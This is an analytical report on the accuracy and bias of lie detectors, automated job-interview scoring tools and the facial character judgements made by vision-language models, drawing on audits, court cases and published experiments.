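John Augustus Larson invented the polygraph in 1921 (O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues, *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing*, 2018). The device records pulse, blood pressure, breathing and often sweating while an examiner asks questions, in a session lasting 90 minutes to four hours. The examiner usually compares reactions to two kinds of question. A relevant question is about the matter under investigation, such as "Did you take the money?" A comparison question makes almost anyone uneasy, such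 as "Have you ever taken something that wasn't yours?" If the relevant question produces the stronger reaction, the examiner concludes that the person is lying.

The comparison question polygraph test only works if innocent people worry more about the comparison question than about the accusation. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review requested by the US Department of Energy, called the theory behind the test quite weak. Anxiety about the test can produce the same reactions as lying, and people can deliberately alter everything the machine measures.

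The polygraph did much better than chance. Across the studies the National Research Council analysed, the median pairwise accuracy was 86%. If the scores follow bell curves, a cut-off halfway between the average scores of liars and truth-tellers would label about 78% of people correctly. The council thought accuracy in real use was lower. Volunteers in mock crimes have little to lose, and in real cases there is often no independent proof of who lied.

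Accuracy is probably lower still in screening, where there is no particular crime to ask about. Two employees who have committed the same minor breach may interpret a general question about security differently, and so react differently. Yet screening is common. The great majority of American police departments were testing job applicants in 2003, according to the National Research Council, although US law restricts testing by private employers.

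Suppose that 10 of 10,000 employees are spies and that the test performs at its laboratory median. A cut-off that catches 8 of the spies will also fail about 2,460 loyal employees. If the agency moves the cut-off so that only 1% of loyal employees fail, about 100 people, it will catch 2 of the 10 spies. The council concluded that any polygraph programme able to find most spies would wrongly implicate hundreds or even thousands of people for each spy it found, and that federal agencies should not rely on the test for screening. According to CBS News, the committee's chairman, Stephen Fienberg, said national security was too important for "such a blunt instrument". He also warned that officials who trusted the polygraph too much might neglect other precautions.

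### Voice stress analysis

Voice stress analysers need only a microphone. Their makers claim that lying causes tiny involuntary tremors in the voice and that software can measure them. The National Research Council found little or no scientific basis for using these analysers to detect lies.

In 2007 Damphousse and colleagues published a field test that compared people's answers about drug use with the results of drug tests. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2019) report in *The politics of deceptive borders* that the Computer Voice Stress Analyzer caught only 15% of the liars on average. They call this worse than chance, but the detection rate alone can't show that. The device did worse than chance only if it flagged truthful people more often than liars. Either way, an officer who relied on it would have believed 85% of the lies.

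Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, spent £2.4 million on a three-year trial of a voice analyser before concluding, around 2010, that the device was not useful. The linguists Anders Eriksson and Francisco Lacerda had examined the same product and found no scientific evidence for its maker's claims. O'Shea and colleagues, who were developing their own lie detector, concluded that voice stress analysis does no better than chance.

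### SPOT

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) used trained observers instead of machines in a programme called Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT). *Aviation Security* (2013), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for Congress, describes how it worked. Officers in pairs watched the checkpoint queue and chatted with passengers, spending less than 30 seconds on each. They had learned 94 signs of stress, fear, deception and the like, and added up points for the signs they saw. If a passenger's score reached a set total, the officers searched the person and their bags while making casual conversation, which took 13 minutes on average. They called the police if the score passed a second threshold or if they found something like a forged document.

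The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) introduced Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT) at 42 airports in fiscal year 2007 without first establishing that the behavioral signs its officers looked for could identify dangerous passengers. By 2012 the program had about 3,000 officers at 176 airports and had cost about $900 million.

At the 49 airports GAO analysed, officers selected about 61,000 passengers in two years. They referred about 8,700 of them to the police, who arrested 365, or 0.6% of those selected. The database listed reasons such as forged documents, drugs, undeclared cash and outstanding warrants, but had no category for terrorism. Air marshals forwarded 50 to 60 cases to other agencies to look for possible links to terrorism, but TSA officials said they rarely, if ever, heard the outcome.

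The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees TSA, defended SPOT with a study it had commissioned in 2007. The study found that SPOT was between 4 and 52 times as likely as random selection to identify a "high-risk" passenger, depending on the definition. GAO found several problems with this comparison:

- Officers knew which passengers had been selected at random and may have searched them less thoroughly.
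- Passengers selected for their behaviour already had enough points to reach the first threshold, while the others usually started near zero. Both groups needed the same total before officers called the police, so the behaviour group was more likely to meet the police and therefore to face arrest.
- Some officers made up their own methods of random selection, for example by calling out a number such as "seven" and stopping the seventh passenger.
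- Most of the arrests in the behaviour group were for things like warrants, drunkenness and disorderly conduct. These arrests don't show that officers could recognise someone planning an attack.

The same study reported that 14 of 41 behavioural signs were linked to at least one high-risk outcome. Chance alone would rarely produce so many, but the records were unreliable, partly because the database limited officers to eight behaviours per passenger. Officers also applied the signs very differently, with referrals ranging from 0 to 26 passengers per 160 hours worked. Of the 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said that colleagues could interpret some signs differently.

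Officers may also have been reacting to passengers' appearance. GAO describes a small 2010 study of a similar programme in another country, where security officials followed up more often on passengers selected for their behaviour than on passengers selected at random. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared the first group with people who looked similar. They concluded that the original result was due more to profiling than to observing behaviour.

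In March 2015 Congress withheld $25 million from TSA's headquarters budget until the agency reported on its evidence. TSA cut the list of signs to 36 and gave GAO 178 sources to support them. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that 137 of these were items such as news articles, opinion pieces and screenshots of medical websites. Only three of the 178 sources provided valid evidence, and they covered 8 of the 36 signs. According to GAO, TSA ended SPOT's successor as a separate programme in fiscal year 2017 and began moving about 2,660 staff into ordinary passenger screening.

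### Ten people in 100,000

Even a much more accurate programme would have struggled to identify attackers, because they are so rare. If 10 of 100,000 travellers intend harm and a tool correctly classifies 80% of both attackers and innocent travellers, which is slightly better than the polygraph in the laboratory, it flags 8 attackers and misses 2. It also flags 20% of the other 99,990 travellers, or 19,998 innocent people, so only about 1 in 2,500 flags is correct. If checking each person takes 13 minutes, as it did under SPOT, officers will spend about 4,300 hours checking the flagged travellers. For half of its flags to be correct while it still catches 8 attackers, the tool could flag only 8 innocent people, so it would have to classify about 99.992% of innocent travellers correctly.

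Supporters can fairly reply that a flag only leads to another check. Flagged travellers are four times as likely as average to intend harm. If officers have time to search a fifth of all passengers anyway, they would search 8 of the attackers using the tool, compared with 2 if they chose passengers at random. A second test with the same accuracy would reduce the flagged group to about 6 attackers and 4,000 innocent people, as long as its errors were unrelated to those of the first. But if both tests respond to nervousness, someone who is afraid of flying may fail both. The final search also has to be able to find evidence, and searching a suitcase can't reveal an intention to do harm.

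### iBorderCtrl

The European Union spent €4.5 million on iBorderCtrl, a research project that ended in 2019 and aimed to speed up checks on travellers from outside the EU. Travellers would register at home and answer questions from an animated border guard in front of a webcam. The software looks for tiny movements, such as an eye going from open to half closed, and summarises 38 measurements for each second of video. A neural network then gives each second a score between −1 for truthful and +1 for deceptive. If an answer has n usable seconds with scores d₁ to dₙ, its overall score is

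D = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)/n.

The software labels the answer truthful if D is −0.05 or lower, deceptive if it is +0.05 or higher, and unknown if it is in between.

O'Shea and colleagues tested this on 32 volunteers, who each answered 13 questions. Fifteen packed a suitcase with ordinary holiday items and told the truth. The other 17 had a false identity and a suitcase with a forbidden item hidden in a perfume box, such as soap powder standing in for drugs. In each of nine trials, the researchers trained the network on 30 people and tested it on the other two, one from each group. It averaged 74% accuracy for the liars and 76% for the truthful people, but its accuracy for individuals ranged from 10% to 100%.

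The margin of error on the 74% is roughly 26 percentage points either way, because there were only nine test results for liars and they varied widely. The network may therefore have done no better than chance. Its accuracy rose to about 96% when the training data included some of each person's video. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik think the network had probably overfitted to these volunteers.

The groups were also badly balanced. Seven of the ten women were in the lying group, compared with 10 of the 22 men, and one of the 38 inputs was the person's sex. The network could therefore have scored better by rating women as more likely to be lying. O'Shea and colleagues acknowledged that the imbalance in sex and ethnicity might have affected the results. Giovanni Buttarelli, then head of the EU's data protection watchdog, told The Intercept he worried the system might discriminate by ethnic origin.

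Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik also object that the webcam recorded 30 frames a second, while researchers typically use 200 to capture microexpressions. This objection may not apply, because O'Shea and colleagues say that their software measures movements smaller than microexpressions and needs no psychological theory of why people make them. But without a theory, the software's accuracy is the only reason to believe that the movements reveal lies. O'Shea and colleagues report that Silent Talker, the older lie detector on which the software is based, was 74% to 87% accurate in early experiments, but they tested the border version on only these 32 people.

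Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik calculate that even if the accuracy figures were right, at least a quarter of travellers would have to be lying for a flag to be more likely right than wrong.

The project later ran pilots with border guards in Hungary, Latvia and Greece. Its official summary, CORDIS's *Intelligent Portable Border Control System*, mentions "very interesting and promising results" but gives no accuracy figures. According to Patrick Breyer's *iBorderCtrl*, the European Commission admitted that the project had not evaluated how many people the software classed as potential liars, how often it was wrong, or whether it made more mistakes with some groups than with others.

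Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, had asked for the project's documents, including its ethics report and legal assessment. The EU's research agency released some but withheld others to protect the commercial interests of the organisations involved, and he sued in March 2019. In December 2021 the EU's General Court ruled partly in his favour, and the agency released many more documents, though with large sections blacked out.

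Breyer appealed, arguing that the public had an overriding interest in seeing the rest because taxpayers had funded the technology and it could affect fundamental rights. The Court of Justice dismissed his appeal on 7 September 2023. According to *Breyer Case*, by the law firm De Bandt, the judges accepted that a publicly funded project can create a genuine public interest in disclosure, but did not think this outweighed the commercial interests. They also said the lower court had been wrong to dismiss the concern about fundamental rights just because the project's rules required participants to respect them, but this did not change the outcome. By Breyer's account, the documents on false positives and discrimination remain secret.

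The Commission had said that iBorderCtrl was only research, with no plan to put a working system into use. Breyer says that a blacked-out part of the project's communications plan, which became readable in 2021, described efforts to promote the legal changes such a system would need. The project said on its website that the technology might put human rights at risk and needed more research before anyone used it, according to the Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021).

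### AVATAR and eye-tracking tests

AVATAR, developed at the University of Arizona, is a kiosk where an animated figure interviews travellers while sensors record their voices and eyes. In 2011 its lead researcher, Jay Nunamaker, said automated methods could reach 80% accuracy, compared with 54% for people, according to City University of Hong Kong's *Deception detection* (2011). The US Department of Homeland Security was funding the work with $16.5 million over six years. At 80%, AVATAR would be about as accurate as the polygraph is in the laboratory, with a much shorter interview.

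The team tested the kiosk on the southern US border and, in 2012, with border guards from several EU countries. In the European experiment, Elkins, Derrick and Gariup gave some participants a document with false details and had them try to pass a checkpoint. They argue that software can detect deception reliably if its developers build a model for the specific context. If so, a good result with one set of questions and travellers is weak evidence of how well the kiosk would work at another border. The handbook chapter *Unobtrusive Deception Detection* similarly accepts that liars don't all behave the same way or show the same bodily signals. Participants with a false document also know that they won't go to prison if the kiosk catches them. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik wrote in 2019 that little was known about the outcomes of such border trials.

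Eye-tracking tests such as EyeDetect measure pupil width and other eye behavior while a person responds to statements on a screen. The idea is that lying takes mental effort, which widens the pupils and slows reading. But a confusing sentence also takes effort, and an alarming one can widen an innocent person's pupils. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik list eye tracking among newer lie detection methods, along with brain scans and thermal cameras. They report that outside researchers who examined many of these methods tended to dispute the developers' accuracy figures, often because the experiments had too few participants.

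### Voice tools for insurers and armed forces

Some companies now sell voice analysis as a measure of "risk". The American company Clearspeed, founded in 2016, asks people a few automated yes-or-no questions and rates their voices. Clearspeed's *Auto Underwriting* suggests that an insurer can quickly approve those rated low-risk and investigate the others. Clearspeed has raised $110 million from investors including the former CIA director David Petraeus, according to InsurTech Insights' *Clearspeed Raises $60 Million in Series D to Scale Voice-Based Risk Tech*. Its customers include the US Department of Defense and American intelligence agencies, and the British insurer Zego renewed its contract in October 2025, according to FF News.

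Clearspeed said in an April 2025 Business Wire press release that its software relies on vocal characteristics "universal to all humans". Its profile on Insurance Thought Leadership advertises unbiased alerts in any language. These are strong claims, because accents, languages and telephone lines all affect the accuracy of software that recognises emotions from speech. The product is also harder to test than a lie detector because it rates "risk". If an honest customer gets a high-risk rating, the company can say that the rating was only a recommendation to look more closely.

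The published success stories don't show how accurate the software is. Fox Business' *Marine veteran turns Iraq War lessons into fraud-fighting tech* reports that Clearspeed screened 715 recruits for Afghan commando units in under 20 hours in 2018, and that several of those it flagged later deserted. But if 5% of all the recruits deserted, a random 100 would also have included about five deserters. To judge the result, a reader would need to know how many recruits the software flagged and how many of the others deserted.

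Fox Business also reports that the insurer Allianz identified more than £92.6 million in fraudulent claims in the first half of 2025, and that its executives called Clearspeed's technology central to this work. The figure doesn't show how much of the fraud Allianz would have found anyway, or how many honest customers the software flagged. Allianz could test the software by having investigators check a random sample of claims without telling them the voice ratings. If the software works, they should find much more fraud among the claims rated high-risk than among the rest.

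### Deterrence and confessions

Defenders of lie detectors argue that even an inaccurate one can be useful, because people who fear it may confess or give up their plans. This is plausible, and the National Research Council accepted that a device can have this effect if people think that it is likely to catch them and that the consequences will be serious. The council also found many anecdotes of people making admissions during polygraph examinations.

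But the council found no direct scientific evidence of how useful the polygraph is for this purpose. It also found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a polygraph than with a switched-off machine they believe is one. If a fake works equally well, the confessions aren't evidence that the real machine detects anything. A bluff also works less well as people learn about it, and a determined attacker can read the auditors' reports on SPOT. Security officials may believe the bluff themselves and relax other precautions.

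Fear of the test affects honest people too. The council warned that polygraph screening might discourage people with rare skills from working in national security. An honest policyholder might drop a claim after hearing that software will analyse their voice, and an insurer that counts every dropped claim as prevented fraud would wrongly include this one.

Experiments could test the defence that the polygraph produces confessions. Investigators could randomly assign suspects to a working machine, a fake one or an ordinary interview, then count the confessions that other evidence confirmed and those it contradicted. Comparing the fake machine with the interview would show the effect of the bluff, and comparing the two machines would show what the measurements add.

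Insurers could test deterrence by announcing voice analysis to a random half of their customers and auditing a sample of claims from both halves, including claims that people dropped. Deterrence would be harder to test at airports, because attacks are too rare to show a difference. TSA could instead announce behaviour screening on randomly chosen days and search bags the same way every day to see whether fewer people carried forbidden items on the announced days. This would measure the effect on smugglers, but terrorists might react differently. In 2017, a decade after SPOT began, TSA had no data on the effectiveness of its behaviour detection programme, according to GAO.

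## Scoring job applicants from video and voice

Many job applicants now answer first-interview questions on camera or by phone, often without a human interviewer, and software scores their answers for a recruiter. Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026) links this trend to a surge in applications produced with AI. Some products score only the applicant's words, while others also score the face or voice.

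### From a recording to a ranking

A speech recogniser first turns the recorded answers into a transcript, which a language model converts into a list of numbers. Some products also measure the voice (pitch, loudness, pauses) or the picture (facial movements, gestures). A neural network that processes whole video frames can also pick up clothes, lighting and the wall behind the applicant, even if its developers don't want it to.

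To turn these numbers into a score, developers need examples with known answers. Some pay trained raters to score old interviews, then train a model to predict those ratings. Others record an employer's current staff and train the model to predict their sales or their supervisors' ratings. These measures are closer to what the employer wants to know, but the employer doesn't have them for the people it turned down, and if a supervisor gives lower ratings to people with a certain accent, the model learns to do the same.

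In a simple version, the model predicts a score ŷ by adding up the numbers with different weights. Developers choose the weights that minimise

Σ(y − ŷ)² + λG²,

where y is the rater's score, G is the gap between the average predictions for two groups, such as men and women, and λ sets how much that gap counts. If λ is zero, the model tends to copy any gap in the raters' scores. A larger λ narrows the gap but usually makes the model agree less with the raters.

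The program then ranks the applicants. If a recruiter has time to watch only 50 of 1,000 recordings, the other 950 applicants are in effect rejected because of their rank, although vendors stress that the employer makes the final decision.

### Hirevue drops the face

The best-known vendor is HireVue, a Utah company that used to score applicants' facial expressions along with their answers. It claimed to measure "cognitive ability", "psychological traits", "emotional intelligence" and "social aptitudes".

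On 6 November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, complained about HireVue to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. EPIC (2019) objected that HireVue judged people by their appearance with a secret algorithm and falsely denied using facial recognition. People often use that term only for identifying someone, and a program can score expressions without doing that. EPIC (2021) described the tools as unproven, invasive and prone to bias.

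HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had removed facial analysis from its assessments. Maurer's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* (2021) reported that the company had stopped using it in March 2020, after internal research found that language analysis had improved so much that visual analysis "no longer significantly added value". Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) reported that HireVue was still using intonation and behaviour as well as language.

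Hirevue's explanation is stronger evidence against facial analysis than EPIC's complaint was. EPIC could only say that nobody had proved the method worked, whereas Hirevue had the recordings to test it and a commercial reason to hope it worked. The finding shows only that faces added little to the words, so faces may still carry information about applicants.

### What vendors sell in 2026

In its *AI Readiness Guide*, Hirevue says that none of its products now analyses facial expressions or emotions. Its scored interviews use only the transcript. A language model fine-tuned on more than 1.5 million interview transcripts processes the text, and a regression with a penalty for group differences scores it on up to 19 competencies, such as adaptability and teamwork. Across 99,411 answers, the scores correlate at 0.69 with those of expert raters. This is good agreement, but the raters judged the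 same interviews, so it doesn't show how well the applicants would do the job.

Hirevue still scores the voice in one respect, through an optional test of English proficiency that covers fluency and pronunciation. The test is part of AI Interviewer, launched in June 2026, which holds a spoken conversation with each applicant and, according to Hirevue (2026), can rank applicants for review before a recruiter calls anyone. An employer may have good reason to test whether customers will understand someone, but a pronunciation score can also penalise an accent that customers would understand.

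Other vendors have also moved away from scoring faces and voices. *Employers Fear Using AI Candidate Assessments*, from SHRM, an American association of human resources professionals, describes new tools that leave out facial expressions and vocal inflections to win back wary employers. Meanwhile, the market for software that conducts interviews is growing. In October 2026, The Professions Cloud's *AI Interviewers Go Mainstream* reported that Dayforce, a maker of workplace software, was buying Ribbon, whose AI runs screening interviews by voice and video. According to SHRM's *The Rise of the AI Interviewers*, some vendors want to automate most of recruitment, while others automate only the interview.

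### A bookshelf and a headscarf

Retorio, a start-up in Munich, made software that its developers said analysed voice, language, gestures and facial expressions in a video to produce a Big Five profile. In 2021 journalists at Bayerischer Rundfunk, the Bavarian public broadcaster, tested it with several hundred clips. The broadcaster's *Blackbox Reporting* (2023) explains that they changed one thing at a time. An actress gave the same answers in the same manner in different outfits, and video producers digitally altered recordings of a varied group of other people.

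Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* reports that an actress's conscientiousness score fell when she put on glasses, and that a headscarf made her score much less neurotic. An Asian man scored much higher on conscientiousness and lower on neuroticism with a bookshelf or a picture behind him than with a plain wall. Darkening a Black woman's video made her score less agreeable and more neurotic. Changes to the sound made little difference.

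The altered videos are a stronger test than the acted ones because an actress can't repeat a performance exactly, while adding a bookshelf to a finished recording leaves every word and expression unchanged. The darkened video is limited evidence of racial bias because only the lighting changed. It does suggest that applicants with poor lighting or cheap cameras could lose points.

Retorio replied that "just like in a normal job interview, these factors are taken into account". That makes sense if the software imitates interviewers, and in a template letter for customers' staff, Retorio did promise a view of applicants "through the eyes of several 1000 recruiters". Such a program predicts how an applicant's personality appears to recruiters, so if they associate bookshelves with diligence, it will rate applicants with bookshelves behind them as more diligent. But Retorio also advertised its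 profiles as a way to remove bias from hiring, which a program can't do by copying recruiters' prejudices.

### Six out of nine for English, in German

Also in 2021, reporters tested two other products, Curious Thing and MyInterview, for MIT Technology Review's *We tested AI interview tools. Here’s what we found*. The reporters advertised an invented office job, and one of them, Hilke Schellmann, applied. Curious Thing interviewed her by phone and gave her 8.5 out of 9 for English. She then retook the interview, answering every question by reading aloud from the German Wikipedia article on psychometrics, and got 6 out of 9. She got the same score when she repeated the test.

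MyInterview rated her German reading a 73% match for the job, which put her in the top half of the people the reporters had asked to apply. Its software transcribed the German as English nonsense that began "So humidity is desk a beat-up". A psychologist working with the company said the program had inferred her personality from her voice rather than her words. Fred Oswald, a psychologist at Rice University, replied that intonation isn't a reliable sign of personality and that employers can't use it for hiring.

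One applicant's result is enough to show that Curious Thing's score could measure something other than English, though not how often these products made mistakes. Its co-founder called the test "an extremely valuable data point", since nobody had tried the system in German before. A better-designed product would have checked the language of the recording before giving a score.

### Measuring the same person twice

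*An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) tested two products more systematically. Humantic AI and Crystal infer personality from the text of a résumé or LinkedIn profile, whereas the Photo Big 5 used the portrait. The team submitted documents from 94 graduate students at New York University, changed something that shouldn't affect the scores, and correlated the students' rankings on each trait before and after the change. A standard textbook gives a correlation of 0.90 as the bare minimum for tests used to make decisions about individuals.

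| What changed | Crystal, lowest to highest trait | Humantic AI, lowest to highest trait |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the résumé | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to above 0.99 |
| LinkedIn profile instead of résumé | 0.23 to 0.53 | 0.18 to 0.71 |
| Same person's LinkedIn profile, 7 to 10 months later | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

When the team submitted a PDF instead of plain text, Crystal's score for "steadiness" doubled for some students, from about 30 to about 60, and halved for others. Humantic AI's scores were largely stable across file formats but not across sources. Its scores roughly followed bell curves. Assuming they do, a correlation of 0.18 between sources means that about 44 in 100 applicants would fall above the median with one document and below it with the other. If the scores were unrelated, it would be 50.

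Even the correlations of 0.18 to 0.71 may be inflated. Many of the résumés linked to the student's LinkedIn profile, and Humantic AI seems to have followed the link. Among the 27 students whose résumés had no LinkedIn link, the correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.30. Once the software had connected an email address to a LinkedIn profile, it returned the same personality for every later résumé with that address, however different the résumé was.

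A test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Saving a file as a PDF doesn't change how steady a person is, so if the score changes, at least one of the two results must be wrong. Suppose each score is the sum of a true value and random error, and that two scores for the same person correlate at ρ. The score can then correlate with anything else, including job performance, at no more than √ρ. For a ρ of 0.23, the maximum is 0.48, which the score would reach only if the true value predicted performance perfectly. With a more realistic correlation of 0.2 between trait and performance, the score would correlate with performance at about 0.10.

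Repeatable scores can still be useless for judging applicants. Crystal gave identical results when the team resubmitted the same résumés a month later, but a program that counted the letters in each applicant's name would do the same. Hirevue's transcript scores should also pass this kind of test, since the same text should get the same score. A harder test would be to interview the same applicants twice, a few weeks apart, with different questions about the same skills.

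### Ordinary interviews and work samples

Employers already have selection methods with a long research record. In a *structured interview*, every applicant answers the same job-related questions, and interviewers score the answers against written descriptions of good and bad ones. In a *work sample*, applicants do a piece of the job, such as repairing an engine or drafting a letter. In 2022 the psychologist Paul Sackett and colleagues re-estimated how well such methods predict job performance, because they thought the corrections in earlier reviews had raised the figures too much.

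| Method | Correlation with job performance | Chance that a top-half scorer is a top-half performer |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 64% |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 61% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 56% |

The percentages use the formula given earlier for bell curves. Sackett and colleagues put the correlation between conscientiousness, measured by questionnaire, and job performance at about 0.19 too. A guess at someone's conscientiousness from a video will usually predict performance less well than the questionnaire does, which is a problem for products that sell personality profiles.

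Hirevue's scored interviews are more like structured interviews than unstructured ones, since they use fixed questions and written scoring scales. If expert ratings correlate with job performance at 0.42, the software's scores correlate with expert ratings at 0.69, and those scores contain no other information about performance, they should correlate with performance at about 0.69 × 0.42 = 0.29. That would make them a better predictor than an unstructured interview. The true figure could be higher or lower, and only a study that follows applicants into the job can establish it.

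Vendors can make a good case for automating interviews. Every applicant gets the same questions, at any hour, from software that doesn't get tired. It also costs little per applicant, so an employer can interview people whom a recruiter would have rejected because of their CVs. Human interviewers also have prejudices. Mark Gray, who used Retorio to hire staff in Denmark, asked MIT Technology Review, "are we a better or worse judge of character?"

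The case for using software because human interviewers are biased is much stronger when the software receives only a transcript than when it analyzes video of the applicant. A transcript leaves out the face and voice, two of the things that prejudice interviewers, but a program trained on recruiters' impressions of videos reintroduces them.

The most encouraging evidence is for using AI to conduct interviews. In research led by Chicago Booth with the recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions, 78% of applicants who had the choice picked an AI interviewer over a human one, according to Fortune's *AI recruiters could be the unlikely solution to career catfishing* (2025). Applicants interviewed by the AI were also more likely to start the job and to still be there after 30 days. But human recruiters evaluated the interviews and decided whom to hire, so these results don't support automated scoring.

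Applicants who already have a job can more easily refuse an AI interview, so an employer may lose experienced candidates without noticing. Cawley (2026), in *Employed job seekers are shunning companies which use AI interviews*, calls AI interviewers impersonal and doesn't blame people for avoiding them.

### Complaints from applicants

In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed a complaint against Hirevue and the software company Intuit on behalf of D.K., a deaf Pawnee woman who had worked for Intuit over several tax seasons. According to the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), Intuit required her to take a Hirevue interview for a promotion, refused her request for human captioning, and turned her down. She received feedback advising her to "practice active listening".

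The complaint argues that speech recognition probably harmed her. A recogniser's *word error rate* is the number of wrong, missing and extra words in its transcript divided by the number of words spoken. Hirevue reports an average below 10% in English, or fewer than 15 errors in a 150-word answer. The ACLU cites a study in which several systems got about half the words wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers, which would be about 75 errors in the same answer. It also cites research that found higher error rates for Black, Latino and Indigenous speakers than for white speakers.

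Hirevue's guide says its scored interviews don't consider accent, because the scoring model receives only text. But if the speech recogniser mistranscribes accented speech, the text contains those errors, and a clear answer can look confused. Penalising differences in scores between groups during training won't correct this for deaf applicants unless the developers know who is deaf. The guide gives the sex, ethnicity and age of the people in its latest rater study, but not how many were disabled.

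Intuit denies the claims, and Hirevue says no AI-backed assessment was used, according to *AI Screening Systems Face Fresh Scrutiny* by Fisher Phillips, an American law firm. If Hirevue is right, a bad transcript can't be why D.K. didn't get the promotion, though missing captions still could be. Hirevue lets applicants opt out of AI scoring and have a recruiter review their answers instead, but applicants may be reluctant to ask for special treatment. D.K. feared that asking to skip the interview would hurt her chances, so she didn't ask.

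A newer complaint concerns a test of how well applicants read other people's faces. On 6 October 2026 the ACLU asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation, whose Emotify test asks applicants to match facial expressions to descriptions of emotions. ACLU (2026) says the test closely resembles clinical tests for autism and may screen out autistic people who could do the job well. Scoring the test also requires a correct answer for each face, which is hard to determine because psychologists dispute what expressions mean.

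## How general-purpose AI models judge people from images

An employer without specialist software can still upload two applicants' portraits to a general-purpose AI model and ask which person looks more competent. The models often answer, and they tend to choose the same faces as people do, though their developers probably didn't set out to teach them to read character.

### How a model links a face with a trait

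A multimodal model usually contains an image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers, and a language model, which generates the answer from those numbers and the user's words. Either part can learn to associate faces with traits.

Many encoders resemble CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. OpenAI collected captioned pictures from the internet and trained two networks together, one for pictures and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, scaled to length one. If vᵢ is the list for picture i and tⱼ the list for caption j, their similarity is sᵢⱼ = vᵢ·tⱼ. For each picture in a batch of N, training increases

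e^(sᵢᵢ/τ) / (e^(sᵢ₁/τ) + … + e^(sᵢₙ/τ)), with n = N,

which is the share that goes to the picture's own caption. The number τ sets how sharply differences in similarity count. Pictures end up close to the kinds of words that people write about them. Suppose websites put "our friendly team" under smiling portraits and "wanted for fraud" under police photographs. A stranger's smiling portrait may then land closer to "trustworthy" than to "untrustworthy", although nobody has ever written a word about that person.

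Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, compared 43 CLIP models with human ratings of faces. The models had learned human impressions, and matched them more closely for traits on which people agreed more. We would expect this if the models learned the impressions from image captions, because shared impressions recur across captions while individual tastes largely cancel out. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), an audit of a widely used collection of captioned pictures, notes that the learned impressions included trustworthiness, which nobody can see in a photograph, and that models trained on more data reproduced human biases more faithfully.

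Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, used 374 words to test CLIP for stereotypes, then found examples of the same stereotypes in a large collection of captioned pictures used to train such models. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) also links bias to training data, based on 131 CLIP models. A larger encoder doesn't reliably reduce bias. According to *Data Matters Most*, it reduced gender bias in OpenAI's CLIP but increased gender and racial bias in OpenCLIP, which uses the same training method on different pictures.

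The encoder responds to how a person is photographed as well as to the person. Hausladen and Knott (2024), in *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model*, varied the age, sex, race, expression, lighting and pose of artificial faces one at a time. Expression affected CLIP's associations more than age did, and lighting affected them as much as age did. A study that compares racial groups photographed under different lighting could therefore mistake the effect of the lighting for racial bias.

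The language model also adds stereotypes from novels, news reports and plays. Shakespeare's Caesar, for example, distrusts Cassius for his "lean and hungry look". In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026) think GPT-4o most likely learned to judge faces from such text. Captions seem at least as plausible a source, since CLIP has the bias on its own and learns only from captioned pictures.

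Developers then tune the model, rewarding answers that people approve of and discouraging offensive ones. This works best for biases developers thought to look for. Lehr and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4o associated men with male-dominated jobs but did not rate male candidates higher when it advised on hiring. Far fewer people worry about prejudice based on facial features such as jaw shape, so developers may not look for it.

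### Thirteen experiments with morphed faces

Lehr and colleagues tested four models in 7,999 trials. Nearly all the trials used computer-generated faces from earlier research, altered to look more or less competent or trustworthy. In these trials, the model had to choose between two versions of the same base face, set 2, 4 or 6 standard deviations apart on one of those traits. The researchers counted how often it chose the face that people would typically rate higher.

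In the first experiment, GPT-4o saw 30 pairs of faces made from ten base faces. It judged each pair 20 times, choosing the more competent person in half of its answers and the more incompetent one in the other half. The order of the faces was switched for half of the answers. Later experiments covered trustworthiness and related traits such as laziness, sincerity and selfishness.

The researchers then asked questions with more at stake, including which person was more likely to be a serial killer, to be arrested for human trafficking, or to defraud the public with a Ponzi scheme. They also asked whom they should hire as president of a large university, whose technology start-up they should invest in, and who should manage their retirement savings. Three newer models answered the questions about competence, hiring and investing.

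| Model and question | All pairs | 6 apart | 4 apart | 2 apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, competence | 87.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o, trustworthiness | 72.7% | 97.0% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| GPT-4o, traits related to competence | 74.6% | 85.6% | 81.4% | 56.9% |
| GPT-4o, traits related to trustworthiness | 73.3% | 91.4% | 71.7% | 56.9% |
| GPT-4o, trustworthiness of monkeys | 66.0% | | | |
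| GPT-4o, serious crimes | 68.7% | 91.1% | 62.2% | 52.8% |
| GPT-4o, hiring and investing | 75.2% | 89.4% | 87.8% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5, competence | 94.3% | 100% | 99.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-5, hiring and investing | 97.0% | 100% | 100% | 91.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, competence | 95.7% | 100% | 100% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, hiring and investing | 87.0% | 88.3% | 96.1% | 76.7% |
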